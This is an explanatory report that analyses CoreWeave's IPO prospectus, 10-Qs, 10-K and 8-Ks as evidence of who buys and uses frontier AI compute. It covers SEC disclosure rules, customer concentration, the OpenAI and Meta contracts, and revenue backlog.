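# CoreWeave's IPO filings as public evidence about frontier compute

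## CoreWeave, its share offering and the disclosure rules behind it

CoreWeave, Inc. is an American cloud company that rents out graphics processing units (GPUs), the processors on which AI companies train and run their models. It is based in Livingston, New Jersey, and its customers include Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. In March 2025 it sold shares to the public for the first time in an initial public offering (IPO) on the Nasdaq exchange. US securities law, enforced by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), requires companies that go public to publish a long account of their business and update it every quarter. CoreWeave has therefore disclosed many facts about its customers, contracts, hardware and debt that AI laboratories and private cloud firms seldom make public.

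CoreWeave sells access to computing power. According to its *Prospectus*, the final offering document for investors, the company leases data center space in the United States, the United Kingdom and elsewhere in Europe, and runs GPUs there in large clusters with its own software. At the time of the offering, all its GPUs came from Nvidia because its customer contracts required Nvidia hardware. Most of its revenue comes from multi-year take-or-pay contracts, under which the customer pays for a minimum amount of computing power whether or not it uses it. CoreWeave calls itself an "AI Hyperscaler", but "hyperscaler" more often means a very large general cloud company such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google. A company whose main business is renting out GPUs for AI is usually called a neocloud.

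Frontier compute is the hardware on which developers train and run the most capable AI models. Training such a model takes a great deal of it, so a record of who has the hardware also shows roughly who could build the model. CoreWeave tells investors that more compute generally gives better models, and that each generation of leading models has needed far more than the last. Hardware is also easier to count than talent or ideas because it comes from a few manufacturers, fills buildings and draws a lot of electricity. Governments need to know who has it if they want to enforce export restrictions on advanced chips or apply safety rules to the leading developers. Researchers use the same information to estimate how large the next training runs could be.

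Renting makes it harder to identify who uses a GPU, because the owner and the user are then different companies. A register of owners would list CoreWeave but not the laboratory whose model is running on the machines. The customer may also be a cloud company that provides the capacity to someone else. Some proposals would require companies to report such facts directly to a government. Securities law exists to protect investors, and the information it produces about compute is a by-product.

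### From crypto mining to a public listing

Michael Intrator, Brian Venturo and Brannin McBee founded CoreWeave in September 2017. It first mined cryptocurrency under the name Atlantic Crypto, as Garfinkle (2025) recounted in *AI startup CoreWeave files for 2025's first big tech IPO*. It launched its cloud platform in 2020 and closed the mining business in September 2022. Revenue grew from $16 million in 2022 to $229 million in 2023 and $1.9 billion in 2024, while the net loss grew from $31 million in 2022 to $863 million in 2024.

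This growth required a lot of outside money. In 2024 CoreWeave spent $8.7 billion on property and equipment, about four and a half times its revenue. Cash from operations covered less than a third of that, and most of the rest came from lenders. The share offering was another source of capital.

CoreWeave sent the SEC a confidential draft of its registration statement on 16 December 2024. Confidential submission lets SEC staff comment on a draft before competitors and the press can read it. CoreWeave added its audited 2024 accounts later because the financial year had not yet ended. The auditor, RSM US LLP, dated its report 22 January 2025. On 3 March 2025 CoreWeave published the registration statement, known as a Form S-1, which publicly disclosed for the first time that two customers had supplied 77% of its 2024 revenue. Bloomberg, citing anonymous sources, had reported that the company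 hoped to raise about $4 billion.

The offering was smaller than planned. The prospectus, dated 27 March 2025, covered 37.5 million shares at $40 each, or $1.5 billion. CoreWeave sold 36.59 million of them and received $1.42 billion before expenses, and existing shareholders sold the remaining 910,000. The founders kept about 80% of the votes, largely through a class of shares with ten votes each.

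The S-1 and the prospectus share most of their text, but the prospectus is the better source because it has the final price and covers the events of March 2025, including a large new agreement with OpenAI. It may still contain less than US law requires of other companies. CoreWeave qualified during the offering as an "emerging growth company", a category with lighter disclosure duties, and told investors that it had used some of the exemptions.

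Since the listing, CoreWeave has filed a 10-Q after each of the first three quarters of the year and a 10-K, with audited financial statements, after the fourth. CoreWeave's *Form 10-K* (2026), the first since the offering, covers 2025 and reached the SEC on 2 March 2026. Between these reports, the company files an 8-K when certain events occur, such as when it signs a major contract or releases quarterly results. It also tells investors to watch its accounts on X and LinkedIn, which it uses to comply with Regulation FD, the SEC rule against giving important news to selected investors first.

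### Which rule produces which fact

The SEC's Regulation S-K governs the descriptive parts of CoreWeave's filings, and US accounting standards, which the Financial Accounting Standards Board writes, govern the accounts and the notes to them. CoreWeave chose to publish some of the facts most useful for tracking compute, though neither set of rules required it to.

| Fact | Why CoreWeave publishes it | Where it appears | Audited once a year? |
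|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue share of each customer at 10% or more | Accounting rule on major customers | Notes to the accounts | Yes |
| Name of the largest customer | Regulation S-K on business and risk factors, applied with judgment | Risk factors | No |
| Contracted revenue not yet delivered | Accounting rule on remaining performance obligations | Notes to the accounts | Yes |
| Text of major contracts | Regulation S-K on exhibits | Exhibits, with redactions | No |
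| Revenue backlog | Company's own measure | Results releases | No |
| Number of GPUs, megawatts of power | Company's own measures | Business description, results releases | No |

Item 101 of Regulation S-K requires a company to describe its business, including any dependence on particular customers that is important to investors. Item 105 requires it to describe the factors that make its shares risky to own. Item 303 requires management to discuss results, cash needs and known trends, which reveals a good deal about planned spending when a company buys GPUs on credit. None of these items requires a count of processors. CoreWeave gave one in its prospectus (more than 250,000 GPUs), but a competitor with the same fleet could describe its business without one.

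The fourth part is Item 601 of the Code of Federal Regulations, *§ 229.601 (Item 601) Exhibits* (2023), which requires companies to file their material contracts as exhibits. Ordinary sales contracts are generally exempt unless the business depends substantially on them, as when one contract accounts for the major part of a company's sales. A cloud company with many small customers might never have to file a customer agreement. If it sells most of its capacity to one or two buyers, the customer concentration that worries investors also brings those contracts into public view.

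The accounting standard on segment reporting requires a company to disclose the revenue from any single customer that supplies 10% or more of its total, but the company need not name the customer. Because the threshold is a percentage, a customer can spend more on compute without being disclosed as the company's revenue grows. In 2024, a customer reached the threshold by paying CoreWeave $192 million over the year. In the third quarter of 2026, when CoreWeave (2026) reported revenue of $3.66 billion, a customer could have spent $350 million, a rate of $1.4 billion a year, without appearing in the note on major customers.

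The accounting standard on revenue requires a company to disclose its remaining performance obligations (RPO), which are the revenue it has under contract for services it has not yet delivered, and to state when it expects to earn that revenue. In its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the quarter that ended on 31 March 2026, CoreWeave expected to recognize 36% of its RPO within 24 months, another 39% in the following 24 months, and the rest by month 84. CoreWeave reduces its RPO by its own estimates of credits it may owe for poor availability, revenue it may lose to late delivery, and committed capacity that it has the right to resell.

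CoreWeave's prospectus shows how disclosures under the two bodies of rules can be read together. In the notes to the accounts, CoreWeave lists a "Customer A" with 35% of revenue in 2023 and 62% in 2024. In the risk factors, it names Microsoft as its largest customer in both years, with the same percentages, so Customer A is Microsoft. CoreWeave did not name its second-largest customer of 2024 in that passage, although that customer also accounted for more than 10% of revenue.

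CoreWeave warns that the letters it uses for customers "may represent different customers than those reported in a previous period", so a reader who sees a Customer A in 2026 needs new evidence before calling it Microsoft. Later filings can also omit names that earlier ones gave. The prospectus describes CoreWeave issuing $350 million in shares to OpenAI alongside the offering, but the 10-Q a year later refers only to "a strategic customer" in the same transaction, so a reader would need the prospectus to identify it.

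### Materiality and redaction

Most of these duties cover only material facts. Under the US Supreme Court's test in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a fact is material when reasonable investors would be substantially likely to see it as important. It added in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size. A company does not always have to disclose a material fact immediately. It must disclose the fact when a specific rule requires it or when silence would make its other statements misleading.

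The test is whether a fact matters to someone deciding whether to buy or sell shares, whose interests only partly overlap with those of someone tracking compute. Whether a customer uses its GPUs to train a new model or to answer questions from users of an old one could matter greatly to a regulator, but an investor in CoreWeave may have little reason to care if the customer pays the same amount under a take-or-pay contract either way. Conversely, the details of founders' voting rights may matter to an investor but are of no use to anyone counting processors.

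Materiality also affects how much of a contract the public can read. Until 2019, a company had to apply to the SEC for confidential treatment to redact part of a contract exhibit. In April of that year the SEC announced, in *New Rules and Procedures for Exhibits Containing Immaterial, Competitively Harmful Information* (2019), that companies could file redacted exhibits without applying if the missing information was not material and publishing it would harm them competitively. The company must mark the exhibit index to show that information is omitted. In November 2020 the SEC replaced the competitive harm condition with an easier one, as the law firm Troutman explained in *SEC Eliminates "Competitive Harm" Requirement for Confidential Treatment of Material Contracts* (2020). The information must now be of a type that the company customarily and actually treats as private.

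The company first decides what to black out, but SEC staff can check its decision. They may ask for the full contract and then send a letter asking the company to justify the extent of its redactions. The law firm Skadden (2024) advises companies to request confidential treatment for the full copy and to ask for its return or destruction afterwards. SEC staff may therefore have seen prices and quantities that the public has not, but the procedure does not provide for sharing them with officials who work on AI.

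Under these rules, a company that redacts the number of GPUs or the price per hour from a contract is claiming that investors do not need that number, and it must be ready to defend this claim to the SEC. Redacting the total contract value is harder to defend when the contract supplies a large part of the company's revenue. Contract exhibits will therefore probably contain more information about money than about hardware.

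### Audited, unaudited and company-defined figures

The annual accounts and their notes have been checked more thoroughly than the other figures in these documents. The auditor, RSM, stated that it had examined the evidence for CoreWeave's 2022 to 2024 accounts "on a test basis", meaning by sampling, to obtain reasonable assurance that they were free of material misstatement. Its opinion covers the note on Customer A, but not the sentence in the risk factors that names Microsoft or the number of GPUs in the summary at the front.

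An audit also works better in a company with good internal controls, and CoreWeave disclosed in its S-1 that its controls had material weaknesses, meaning flaws serious enough that a material error in the accounts could go unnoticed. Garfinkle reported that the company expected the repairs to take until 2026. In its report for the first quarter of 2026, CoreWeave still said it could not promise to fix the weaknesses. They are a reason for some caution about small differences between quarters, though they do not show that any published figure is wrong, and the auditor signed the accounts knowing about them.

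CoreWeave's quarterly accounts are unaudited. The company prepares them on the same basis as the annual accounts but leaves out some of the notes, and it tells readers to use them together with the last 10-K. Its press releases give results before the full reports are filed. CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026) of 26 February 2026 contains the 2025 results, four days before the company filed its annual report for that year.

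Company-defined measures are the least tied to accounting rules. Some adjust ordinary accounting figures. For 2024, CoreWeave reported a net loss of $863 million and an "adjusted net loss" of $65 million. The gap is large, but readers can trace it because the company publishes a reconciliation showing each item it added back. They can check revenue backlog only in part. CoreWeave defines backlog as remaining performance obligations (RPO), which have a basis in the accounting standard, plus other amounts that management estimates the company will recognize as revenue under committed contracts, provided that it delivers the service.

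Physical measures are not derived from any accounting figure. "Active power" is the electricity that CoreWeave's data centers now receive, and "contracted power" is the total it has secured, including for sites that are not yet running. The company decides what to include, how to round and when to stop publishing a number. It also tends to give minimums, and a statement that it runs "more than" a certain number of GPUs doesn't show how much larger the fleet is.

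### Liability for a false statement

No government agency confirms these figures before investors see them. SEC staff comment on a registration statement, but the prospectus cover carries the standard notice that the SEC has not "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the document. The audit and the threat of lawsuits give investors reason to trust the figures, though that threat is stronger for some documents than for others.

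Legal liability for misleading statements is strongest for the prospectus. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in the offering can sue if the registration statement, which includes the prospectus, contained an untrue statement of a material fact or omitted a material fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They do not have to prove intent to deceive, and the company has almost no defense, even for an honest mistake. Directors and underwriters can escape liability by showing that they investigated with reasonable care, which gives them a reason to check the company's claims beforehand. Section 12(a)(2) of the same act adds a claim against those who sell shares using a misleading prospectus.

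Investors have more to prove when a false statement appears in a periodic report. They usually sue under Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against securities fraud, and must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about it. Section 18 of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 also lets investors sue over documents "filed" with the SEC, such as the 10-K, but they must have relied on the false statement, and good faith is a defense for the company. The chief executive and chief financial officer must also personally certify each 10-K and 10-Q.

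Results releases and earnings calls carry less legal risk. In its 8-K of February 2026, CoreWeave stated that the attached results release "shall not be deemed 'filed'" for the purposes of Section 18. This is normal practice and leaves the main risk as Rule 10b-5, which also applies to what executives say on a call. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives extra protection to forward-looking statements, such as forecasts, if suitable warnings accompany them. That protection does not extend to an initial public offering, so a forecast in the prospectus was riskier for CoreWeave than the same forecast on a call a year later.

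CoreWeave left its 2026 financial guidance out of the February release and gave it on the call. In the release's warnings, it also listed the estimated amounts that revenue backlog includes beyond remaining performance obligations (RPO) as forward-looking statements. The best-supported figures cover revenue CoreWeave has already earned, so a reader who wants to know how much compute it will have next year has to rely mostly on statements with the weakest legal backing.

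## How much revenue came from Microsoft and other customers

Microsoft accounted for 62% of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024, and an unnamed second customer accounted for another 15%. Revenue has since spread across more customers. In the third quarter of 2026, the customer CoreWeave lists as Customer B accounted for 30%, while Customer A, by far the largest a year earlier, accounted for 24%.

The table below gives these shares in dollars, calculated by multiplying each share by CoreWeave's total revenue for the period. The shares for the first quarters of 2025 and 2026 come from CoreWeave's 10-Q of May 2026. The other quarterly shares come from *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026), an article for investors that copied them from the 10-Qs the company filed in August and November.

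| Customer | Period | CoreWeave's revenue | Customer's share | Revenue from customer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 2023 | $229 million | 35% | $80 million |
| Microsoft | 2024 | $1.9 billion | 62% | $1.2 billion |
| Second-largest customer | 2024 | $1.9 billion | 15% | $290 million |
| Customer A | 2025 | $5.13 billion | about 67% (estimate) | $3.4 billion |
| Customer A | Q1 2025 | $982 million | 72% | $707 million |
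| Customer A | Q3 2025 | $1,365 million | 67% | $915 million |
| Customer A | Q1 2026 | $2,078 million | 45% | $935 million |
| Customer A | Q2 2026 | $2,575 million | 36% | $927 million |
| Customer A | Q3 2026 | $3,661 million | 24% | $879 million |
| Customer B | Q1 2026 | $2,078 million | 20% | $416 million |
| Customer B | Q2 2026 | $2,575 million | 26% | $670 million |
| Customer B | Q3 2026 | $3,661 million | 30% | $1,098 million |
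| Customer C | Q2 2026 | $2,575 million | 10% | $258 million |

Customer A accounted for an estimated 67% of revenue in 2025. In the first nine months, it accounted for $2.49 billion, or 70% of revenue. If it added about $925 million in the fourth quarter, midway between the amounts for the quarters on either side, its total for the year was $3.4 billion. Equibles, a website that indexes company filings, gives the year's total revenue as $5.13 billion.

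CoreWeave rounds each customer's share of revenue to a whole percentage, so the dollar amounts are approximate. For the third quarter of 2026, rounding alone could make each amount too high or too low by up to $18 million.

The revenue figures also differ from the cash that customers paid. CoreWeave records revenue as it provides the service, and customers often pay well before that. In November 2026, CoreWeave expected about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits over the following three months, more than twice its third-quarter revenue. Revenue also doesn't measure how heavily customers used the GPUs. About 98% of revenue came from committed contracts in the first quarter of 2026, and Sean reports the same percentage for the third quarter. Under a take-or-pay contract, CoreWeave can earn as much from an idle GPU as from one in use.

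### A smaller share of a larger company

Customer A's spending rose or held steady for most of the period, even as its share of CoreWeave's revenue fell. Between the first quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, its share dropped from 72% to 45%, while revenue from it grew by about a third, from $707 million to $935 million. CoreWeave's total revenue more than doubled over the same year, so revenue from other customers grew much faster.

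Revenue from Customer A stopped growing in 2026. Rounding could explain the small difference between the first and second quarters, but not the drop of about 5% in the third, which also left revenue slightly below its level a year earlier. Customer A may have had fewer GPUs available, but a contract renewed at a lower price or credits for poor availability would also reduce revenue.

Quarterly revenue from Customer B rose at least eightfold in a year, from less than $137 million (less than 10% of CoreWeave's revenue) in the third quarter of 2025 to $1.1 billion in the same quarter of 2026. That increase made up more than 40% of the $2.3 billion rise in CoreWeave's quarterly revenue over the same period.

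Revenue from customers other than A and B also grew quickly, from at most $450 million in the third quarter of 2025 to about $1.68 billion in the third quarter of 2026. None of these customers reached the 10% threshold of $366 million in the later quarter, so at least five companies must have shared that revenue. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* also states that the number of customers committed to spending at least $1 million grew by about 150% during 2025, and that no customer made up more than 35% of the company's revenue backlog at the end of the year, compared with 85% at the start.

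The 10% disclosure threshold can hide a large buyer. Customer C supplied 10% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, about $258 million, and less than 10% in the third. Sean points out that this does not prove the account shrank. CoreWeave's total revenue had grown so much that Customer C could have spent 40% more than in the previous quarter and still fallen below the threshold.

### Which companies are behind the letters

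These comparisons assume that each letter stands for the same company throughout. CoreWeave warns that the letters can change between reports, so Sean concludes that Customer A in 2025 and Customer A in 2026 may be different buyers, even when they appear in the same row of a table.

The 10-Q for the first quarter of 2026 contains evidence that each letter refers to the same customer throughout a single report. In the same note, CoreWeave also uses the letters for its receivables, the bills that customers have not yet paid. Customers A and D owed 68% and 11% of the total at the end of December 2025, and Customers A, B and C owed 39%, 17% and 22% at the end of March 2026. If CoreWeave had assigned new letters for each date, it would probably have called the second debtor in December Customer B, but it used D because B and C already stood for others. The table for the third quarter of 2026 also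 fits this reading, since CoreWeave listed a customer with 24% of revenue above one with 30%, which would be odd if it had ranked the customers again.

It is easier to test whether the letters referred to the same companies throughout the 2026 reports, because the November 10-Q also gives shares for the first nine months of the year: 33% for Customer A and 26% for Customer B. The three quarterly amounts for Customer A add up to $2.74 billion, or 33% of CoreWeave's $8.31 billion in revenue for those months. The amounts for Customer B add up to $2.18 billion, or 26%. Both match the published shares. If the two companies had swapped letters before the third quarter, the company labeled Customer A in the November report would have supplied only 24% of nine-month revenue. Customers A and B were therefore almost certainly the same two companies in all three reports. The match also makes it unlikely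 that Sean miscopied the figures. Customer C is below 10% in the nine-month column, so this test can't show whether its letter always referred to the same company.

Customer A is very probably Microsoft. The matching percentages in the prospectus confirm this for 2023 and 2024. For 2025, it is an inference from Microsoft's earlier spending, which averaged about $300 million per quarter in 2024. Customer A was the only customer that reached 10% of revenue in the first quarter of 2025, so if it were another company, Microsoft would have supplied less than $98 million. Microsoft's spending would then have fallen by two-thirds while CoreWeave was growing rapidly, even though most of CoreWeave's revenue came from multi-year contracts that make such a fall difficult. The 10-Q that compares the first quarters of 2025 and 2026 uses the same letter for the same customer in both periods, so if Customer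 A was Microsoft in 2025, it was also Microsoft in 2026.

Revenue amounts, as well as the customer letters, suggest that Microsoft was Customer A in the first quarter of 2026. If Microsoft still supplied at least the $707 million that it apparently did a year earlier, it must have been Customer A, because Customer B supplied only $416 million and every other customer supplied less.

Customer B is harder to identify. CNA's *CoreWeave raises revenue forecast as AI demand defies growing doubts* (2026) lists Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic among CoreWeave's customers but does not give the amount each one spends. Since Microsoft is already accounted for, the other three are the obvious candidates, though CNA did not present its list as complete.

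According to Sean, CoreWeave's November 10-Q attributed about 90% of the year's increase in quarterly revenue to existing customers. New customers therefore contributed at most about $230 million of the increase. Customer B's spending rose by at least $960 million, so Customer B must be an existing customer, however CoreWeave defines that term. OpenAI fits because it signed a large agreement with CoreWeave in March 2025. Meta, which also has a multibillion-dollar contract, fits too.

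CoreWeave's press releases do little to identify Customer B. Its results release for the third quarter of 2026 listed OpenAI alphabetically with Cohere, Jane Street, Perplexity and other existing customers that had expanded their business with the company, but gave no amounts. A customer can appear in such a list after a small order, and a very large buyer may prefer not to be listed, so the release is weak evidence that OpenAI is Customer B. A passage that named a customer and gave the same percentage as the accounts would settle the question, as one in the prospectus did for Microsoft.

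A customer's growth can show up in receivables before it shows up in revenue shares. At the end of March 2026, Customer C owed CoreWeave about $466 million, although it had accounted for less than $208 million of revenue that quarter. CoreWeave had probably billed it in advance, since the company mentions advance invoicing when it explains the change in its deferred revenue. The next quarter, a Customer C was listed among the customers with at least 10% of revenue. If this was the same company, readers could have spotted a new major customer about three months earlier from the receivables. They could then look for a contract announcement of a suitable size and date, though such a match would be weaker evidence of the customer's identity than a matching percentage.

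### The paying customer and the user

Identifying a customer, even with certainty, shows only who signed the contract. CoreWeave would report the same revenue whether Microsoft used the GPUs for its own AI products or provided them to one of its cloud customers.

OpenAI is the most important company that may have used CoreWeave's capacity through Microsoft. Microsoft has supplied OpenAI with computing power for years, so some of the capacity Microsoft rented from CoreWeave may well have run OpenAI's models. Each customer's share of revenue doesn't show whether it did. OpenAI has also bought from CoreWeave directly since 2025, so its work could run in CoreWeave's data centers under two customer names.

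The published figures leave OpenAI's share of CoreWeave's revenue very uncertain. If Customer B is OpenAI, its direct purchases supplied 30% of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If Microsoft also passed all its capacity on to OpenAI, OpenAI used the capacity behind 54%. If Customer B is instead Meta, OpenAI's direct share was below 10%, and its total, including anything it received through Microsoft, could be anywhere from almost nothing to 34%. The extremes are possible but unlikely.

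CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, wrote to shareholders in the annual report that nine of the ten leading model providers "rely on CoreWeave Cloud". He did not name the nine or say how many have their own contracts with CoreWeave. Since only two or three customers have each accounted for more than 10% of revenue in any quarter of 2026, most of the nine must either buy modest amounts directly or get their capacity through another company.

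The main risk in adding up frontier compute is counting the same hardware more than once. A GPU that CoreWeave owns, Microsoft rents and OpenAI uses could appear in estimates for all three companies. Microsoft's filings may show some of its spending on rented capacity, but a researcher would also need to know who used that capacity to remove the overlap.

Some of the revenue has little to do with frontier models. Jane Street is a trading firm, and CoreWeave's November release also names the design company Canva and the publishing platform Substack as customers. Such buyers may run sizable AI systems without training anything near the frontier. Their spending is part of the 46% of third-quarter revenue that CoreWeave does not break down by customer, which also includes spending by AI laboratories whose purchases fall below the disclosure threshold.

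### Weaknesses in financial controls

All these calculations depend on CoreWeave's accounting, and the company had still not fixed the material weaknesses in its controls more than a year after its IPO. It listed its ability to fix them among the forward-looking statements in both its annual report for 2025 and its 10-Q of May 2026.

The auditor had also not yet given a separate opinion on the controls. Companies tick a box on the cover of the 10-K if their auditor has reported on their controls under Section 404(b) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and CoreWeave left it blank for 2025. SEC rules exempt newly public companies from this requirement in their first annual report. CoreWeave should need the opinion for its 2026 report, because it is far too large to qualify for a longer exemption. The auditor's opinion would be better evidence that the controls had been fixed than the company's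 own assurance.

These weaknesses do little to undermine the broad picture. CoreWeave earns most of its revenue from a few very large contracts, which an auditor can check against signed agreements, invoices and bank records. Microsoft's 62% share of 2024 revenue comes from audited accounts. The figures for the third quarter of 2026 are unaudited, but only a large error would change the order of the two biggest customers. CoreWeave would have had to credit Customer B with about $110 million that came from Customer A.

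Small changes in customer revenue deserve less trust, especially from one quarter to the next. CoreWeave has to decide when it has delivered a block of capacity and how much to deduct for delays or poor availability. If it recorded revenue in September that belonged in October, customer shares would shift in both quarters. The quarterly and nine-month figures would still agree despite the error, because both come from the same records. The $48 million decline in revenue from Customer A between the second and third quarters of 2026 is small enough for such an error to matter. An error could also affect whether Customer C appears on the second-quarter list, since it was only just large enough to be included.

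## Contracts and backlog with OpenAI, Meta and others

Between March 2025 and March 2026, OpenAI and Meta committed to pay CoreWeave up to $57.6 billion under five agreements. CoreWeave's revenue backlog, which covers all its committed contracts, including these, reached $132.5 billion in September 2026. Unlike revenue figures, the contracts show who has reserved capacity for later years. But CoreWeave still has to build much of that capacity, and in 2025 construction problems delayed some of it for months while the backlog kept growing.

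### The named contracts

| Customer | Date | Value | Runs to | Main document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | March 2025 | up to $11.9 billion | October 2030 | Press release, 10-Q |
| OpenAI | May 2025 | up to $4.0 billion | April 2029 | 10-Q |
| OpenAI | September 2025 | up to $6.5 billion | – | 8-K |
| Meta | September 2025 | up to about $14.2 billion | 2031 | 8-K |
| Meta | March 2026 | about $21 billion | December 2032 | 8-K |
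| Nvidia | Disclosed September 2025 | $6.3 billion | 2032 | SEC filing |

CoreWeave (2025) announced its first agreement with OpenAI on 10 March 2025, shortly before the IPO. As part of the deal, it promised OpenAI $350 million of its own shares, which it issued on 31 March at the IPO price. CoreWeave calls the shares a "contract incentive" in its accounts. Accounting rules generally treat such a payment to a customer as a discount, in this case about 3%. That would explain why CoreWeave counts only $11.55 billion of future revenue from the $11.9 billion agreement in its prospectus.

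When CoreWeave disclosed the second commitment on an earnings call in May 2025, it described the customer only as an enterprise AI company, Fortune reported. A 10-Q filed the next day named OpenAI and, according to the stock research site TipRanks, gave the end dates of the first two commitments. The third agreement brought the total to about $22.4 billion, according to the announcement in Signal Integrity Journal.

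CoreWeave reported its OpenAI and Meta contracts under different parts of Form 8-K. CoreWeave (2025) put the September agreement with OpenAI under Item 1.01, which gives companies four business days to disclose a material agreement outside the ordinary course of business. CoreWeave's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) lists the $21 billion Meta order under Item 8.01, which covers events that a company chooses to report. CoreWeave and Meta signed the order on 31 March 2026, and CoreWeave disclosed it on 9 April, later than Item 1.01 would have allowed. CoreWeave apparently regarded even a $21 billion order as ordinary business. A competitor that took the same view could have left such an order out of its 8-Ks.

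The $21 billion covers new capacity until 20 December 2032 and capacity that Meta had an option to take under an earlier order, which runs until 10 April 2032. CoreWeave does not break down the sum between the two. Both fall under a master services agreement from December 2023, which sets the general terms for all of Meta's orders.

The table leaves out Anthropic's 2026 agreement with CoreWeave because CNA gives no amount for it. It also leaves out Microsoft, so readers have to estimate Microsoft's commitments from the backlog.

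The Nvidia contract is a backstop that requires Nvidia to buy any capacity CoreWeave's other customers do not use, according to Bloomberg Law's *CoreWeave Says Nvidia Cloud Contract Valued at $6.3 Billion* (2025). If those customers use all the capacity, Nvidia may owe little or nothing. Adding the $6.3 billion to the value of the other contracts could therefore count the same GPUs twice.

CoreWeave's press releases give some idea of what customers planned to run. The company announced OpenAI's first agreement as capacity for training models and serving users, and the September expansion as capacity for training OpenAI's next models. CoreWeave (2026) presented the Meta order as capacity for inference, which means running finished models. That description comes from a press release attached to the 8-K. CoreWeave's description of the contract does not mention inference, so Meta may be free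 to use the GPUs for training later.

The contracts also help identify Customer B, which supplied $1.1 billion of CoreWeave's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. If OpenAI paid its first two commitments evenly from the start of 2026 to their end dates, it would pay about $900 million a quarter, and the third agreement would add a few hundred million. Meta's first order, paid evenly through 2031, would bring in only about $590 million a quarter. OpenAI is therefore the better match, but Meta remains possible because it may have had other orders under its 2023 agreement, and some of the capacity it ordered in March 2026 may already have been running.

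### RPO and revenue backlog

Revenue backlog is RPO plus management's estimates of other contracted revenue. In CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), executives reported a backlog of $55.6 billion and said RPO had reached $50 billion, so those estimates made up at most about a tenth of backlog.

| Date | Measure | Amount | Largest customer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | RPO | $9.9 billion | – |
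| December 2024 | RPO | $15.1 billion | about 85% |
| June 2025 | Backlog | about $30 billion | about 50% |
| September 2025 | Backlog | $55.6 billion | about 35% |
| December 2025 | Backlog | $66.8 billion | no more than 35% |
| March 2026 | RPO | $98.8 billion | – |
| June 2026 | Backlog | $104.2 billion | about 34% (estimate) |
| September 2026 | Backlog | $132.5 billion | 27% to 45% (estimate) |

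The almost ninefold increase from RPO in 2024 to backlog in 2026 slightly overstates growth, because backlog is the broader measure. Both totals include services that customers have already paid for, so neither equals the cash CoreWeave has yet to receive. At the end of March 2026, CoreWeave had $7.5 billion in deferred revenue, mostly for services it had billed but not yet delivered.

Backlog falls as CoreWeave delivers services and rises when customers sign new contracts. In the third quarter of 2026, it grew by $28.3 billion even though CoreWeave earned about $3.6 billion from committed contracts. New commitments, less any cancellations, must therefore have totaled about $32 billion. Customers had signed most of these early in the quarter. CoreWeave's *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand* (2026) reports more than $25 billion in commitments that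 came too late for the June figure.

The signing date of a single contract can change a quarterly total considerably. Meta signed its $21 billion order on the last day of the first quarter of 2026. That order equals about a fifth of the $98.8 billion RPO that CoreWeave reported for the same date.

Backlog can also grow without any new hardware. Intrator told investors in November 2025 that a customer renting more than 10,000 H100s, an Nvidia GPU from 2022, had renewed its contract two quarters early at a price within 5% of the old one. The renewal added to backlog, but the GPUs were already running, so an estimate that converted every new dollar of backlog into new GPUs would count them twice.

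### Which customers the backlog comes from

The customer with about 85% of CoreWeave's backlog at the start of 2025 was almost certainly Microsoft. That share of the $15.1 billion in remaining performance obligations would have been worth about $12.8 billion. Adding the $11.55 billion from OpenAI raises the total to $26.65 billion and lowers that customer's share to 48%. This fits CoreWeave's statement in its prospectus that Microsoft would account for less than 50% of contracted revenue once the OpenAI agreement was included. If another customer had held the 85%, Microsoft's share would have been at most 15%, and CoreWeave would have had little reason to describe it as below 50%.

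OpenAI was probably the largest customer in CoreWeave's backlog by June 2025. CoreWeave reported that its largest customer made up about 50% of the backlog. The total was then about $30 billion, since CoreWeave added more than $25 billion in the following quarter and ended it with $55.6 billion. OpenAI's first two commitments, less the $350 million in shares, came to $15.55 billion, or about 52% of the June total. Microsoft had started the year with $12.8 billion and had since used about $1.6 billion, so its share was less than 40% unless it signed new orders.

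The largest customer therefore probably changed between the 85% and 50% figures. The same change took much longer to appear in revenue. Customer A, very probably Microsoft, still supplied 67% of revenue in the third quarter of 2025, and Customer B did not overtake it until a year later. In this case, the backlog figures showed who would be using CoreWeave's capacity more than a year in advance.

The same calculation fits the September 2025 figures less well. By then, OpenAI's three agreements came to about $22 billion, or 40% of backlog, but CoreWeave said that no customer had more than about 35%. Revenue that CoreWeave had already earned cannot explain the whole gap. Customers other than Customer A had supplied about $1.1 billion in the first nine months of the year, and even if all of it had come from OpenAI, OpenAI's share of backlog would still have been 38%. CoreWeave may have rounded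 the share down, and it may also have left some of the "up to" amounts out of its backlog because it did not expect to earn them.

For 2026, the best available estimate comes from Meta's two orders, which total $35.2 billion, or 34% of the June backlog before subtracting any revenue CoreWeave had already earned from them. Meta had probably replaced OpenAI as the largest customer by then. Its share of the September backlog was about 27% if it signed none of that quarter's new commitments, and about 45% if it signed all of the first $25 billion.

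The five OpenAI and Meta agreements in the first table account for at most 43% of the September backlog. At least $75 billion must come from other contracts, including those with Microsoft and Anthropic and any later orders from OpenAI and Meta. A list of announced deals would therefore omit more than half of CoreWeave's contracted revenue.

### When the revenue is due

CoreWeave's 10-Q for the first quarter of 2026 divides its $98.8 billion of RPO into three periods. The dollar amounts below come from multiplying each period's share by that total.

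| Period | Share of RPO | Amount | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 to March 2028 | 36% | $35.6 billion | $17.8 billion |
| April 2028 to March 2030 | 39% | $38.5 billion | $19.3 billion |
| April 2030 to March 2033 | 25% | $24.7 billion | $8.2 billion |

The average for the first period does not show how steeply revenue rises during 2026. CoreWeave's *Disciplined Growth at Scale Drives Record Third Quarter Revenue and Expanding Margins* (2026) forecasts full-year revenue of $13.0 billion to $13.3 billion, which implies $4.7 billion to $5.0 billion in the fourth quarter, compared with $2.1 billion in the first.

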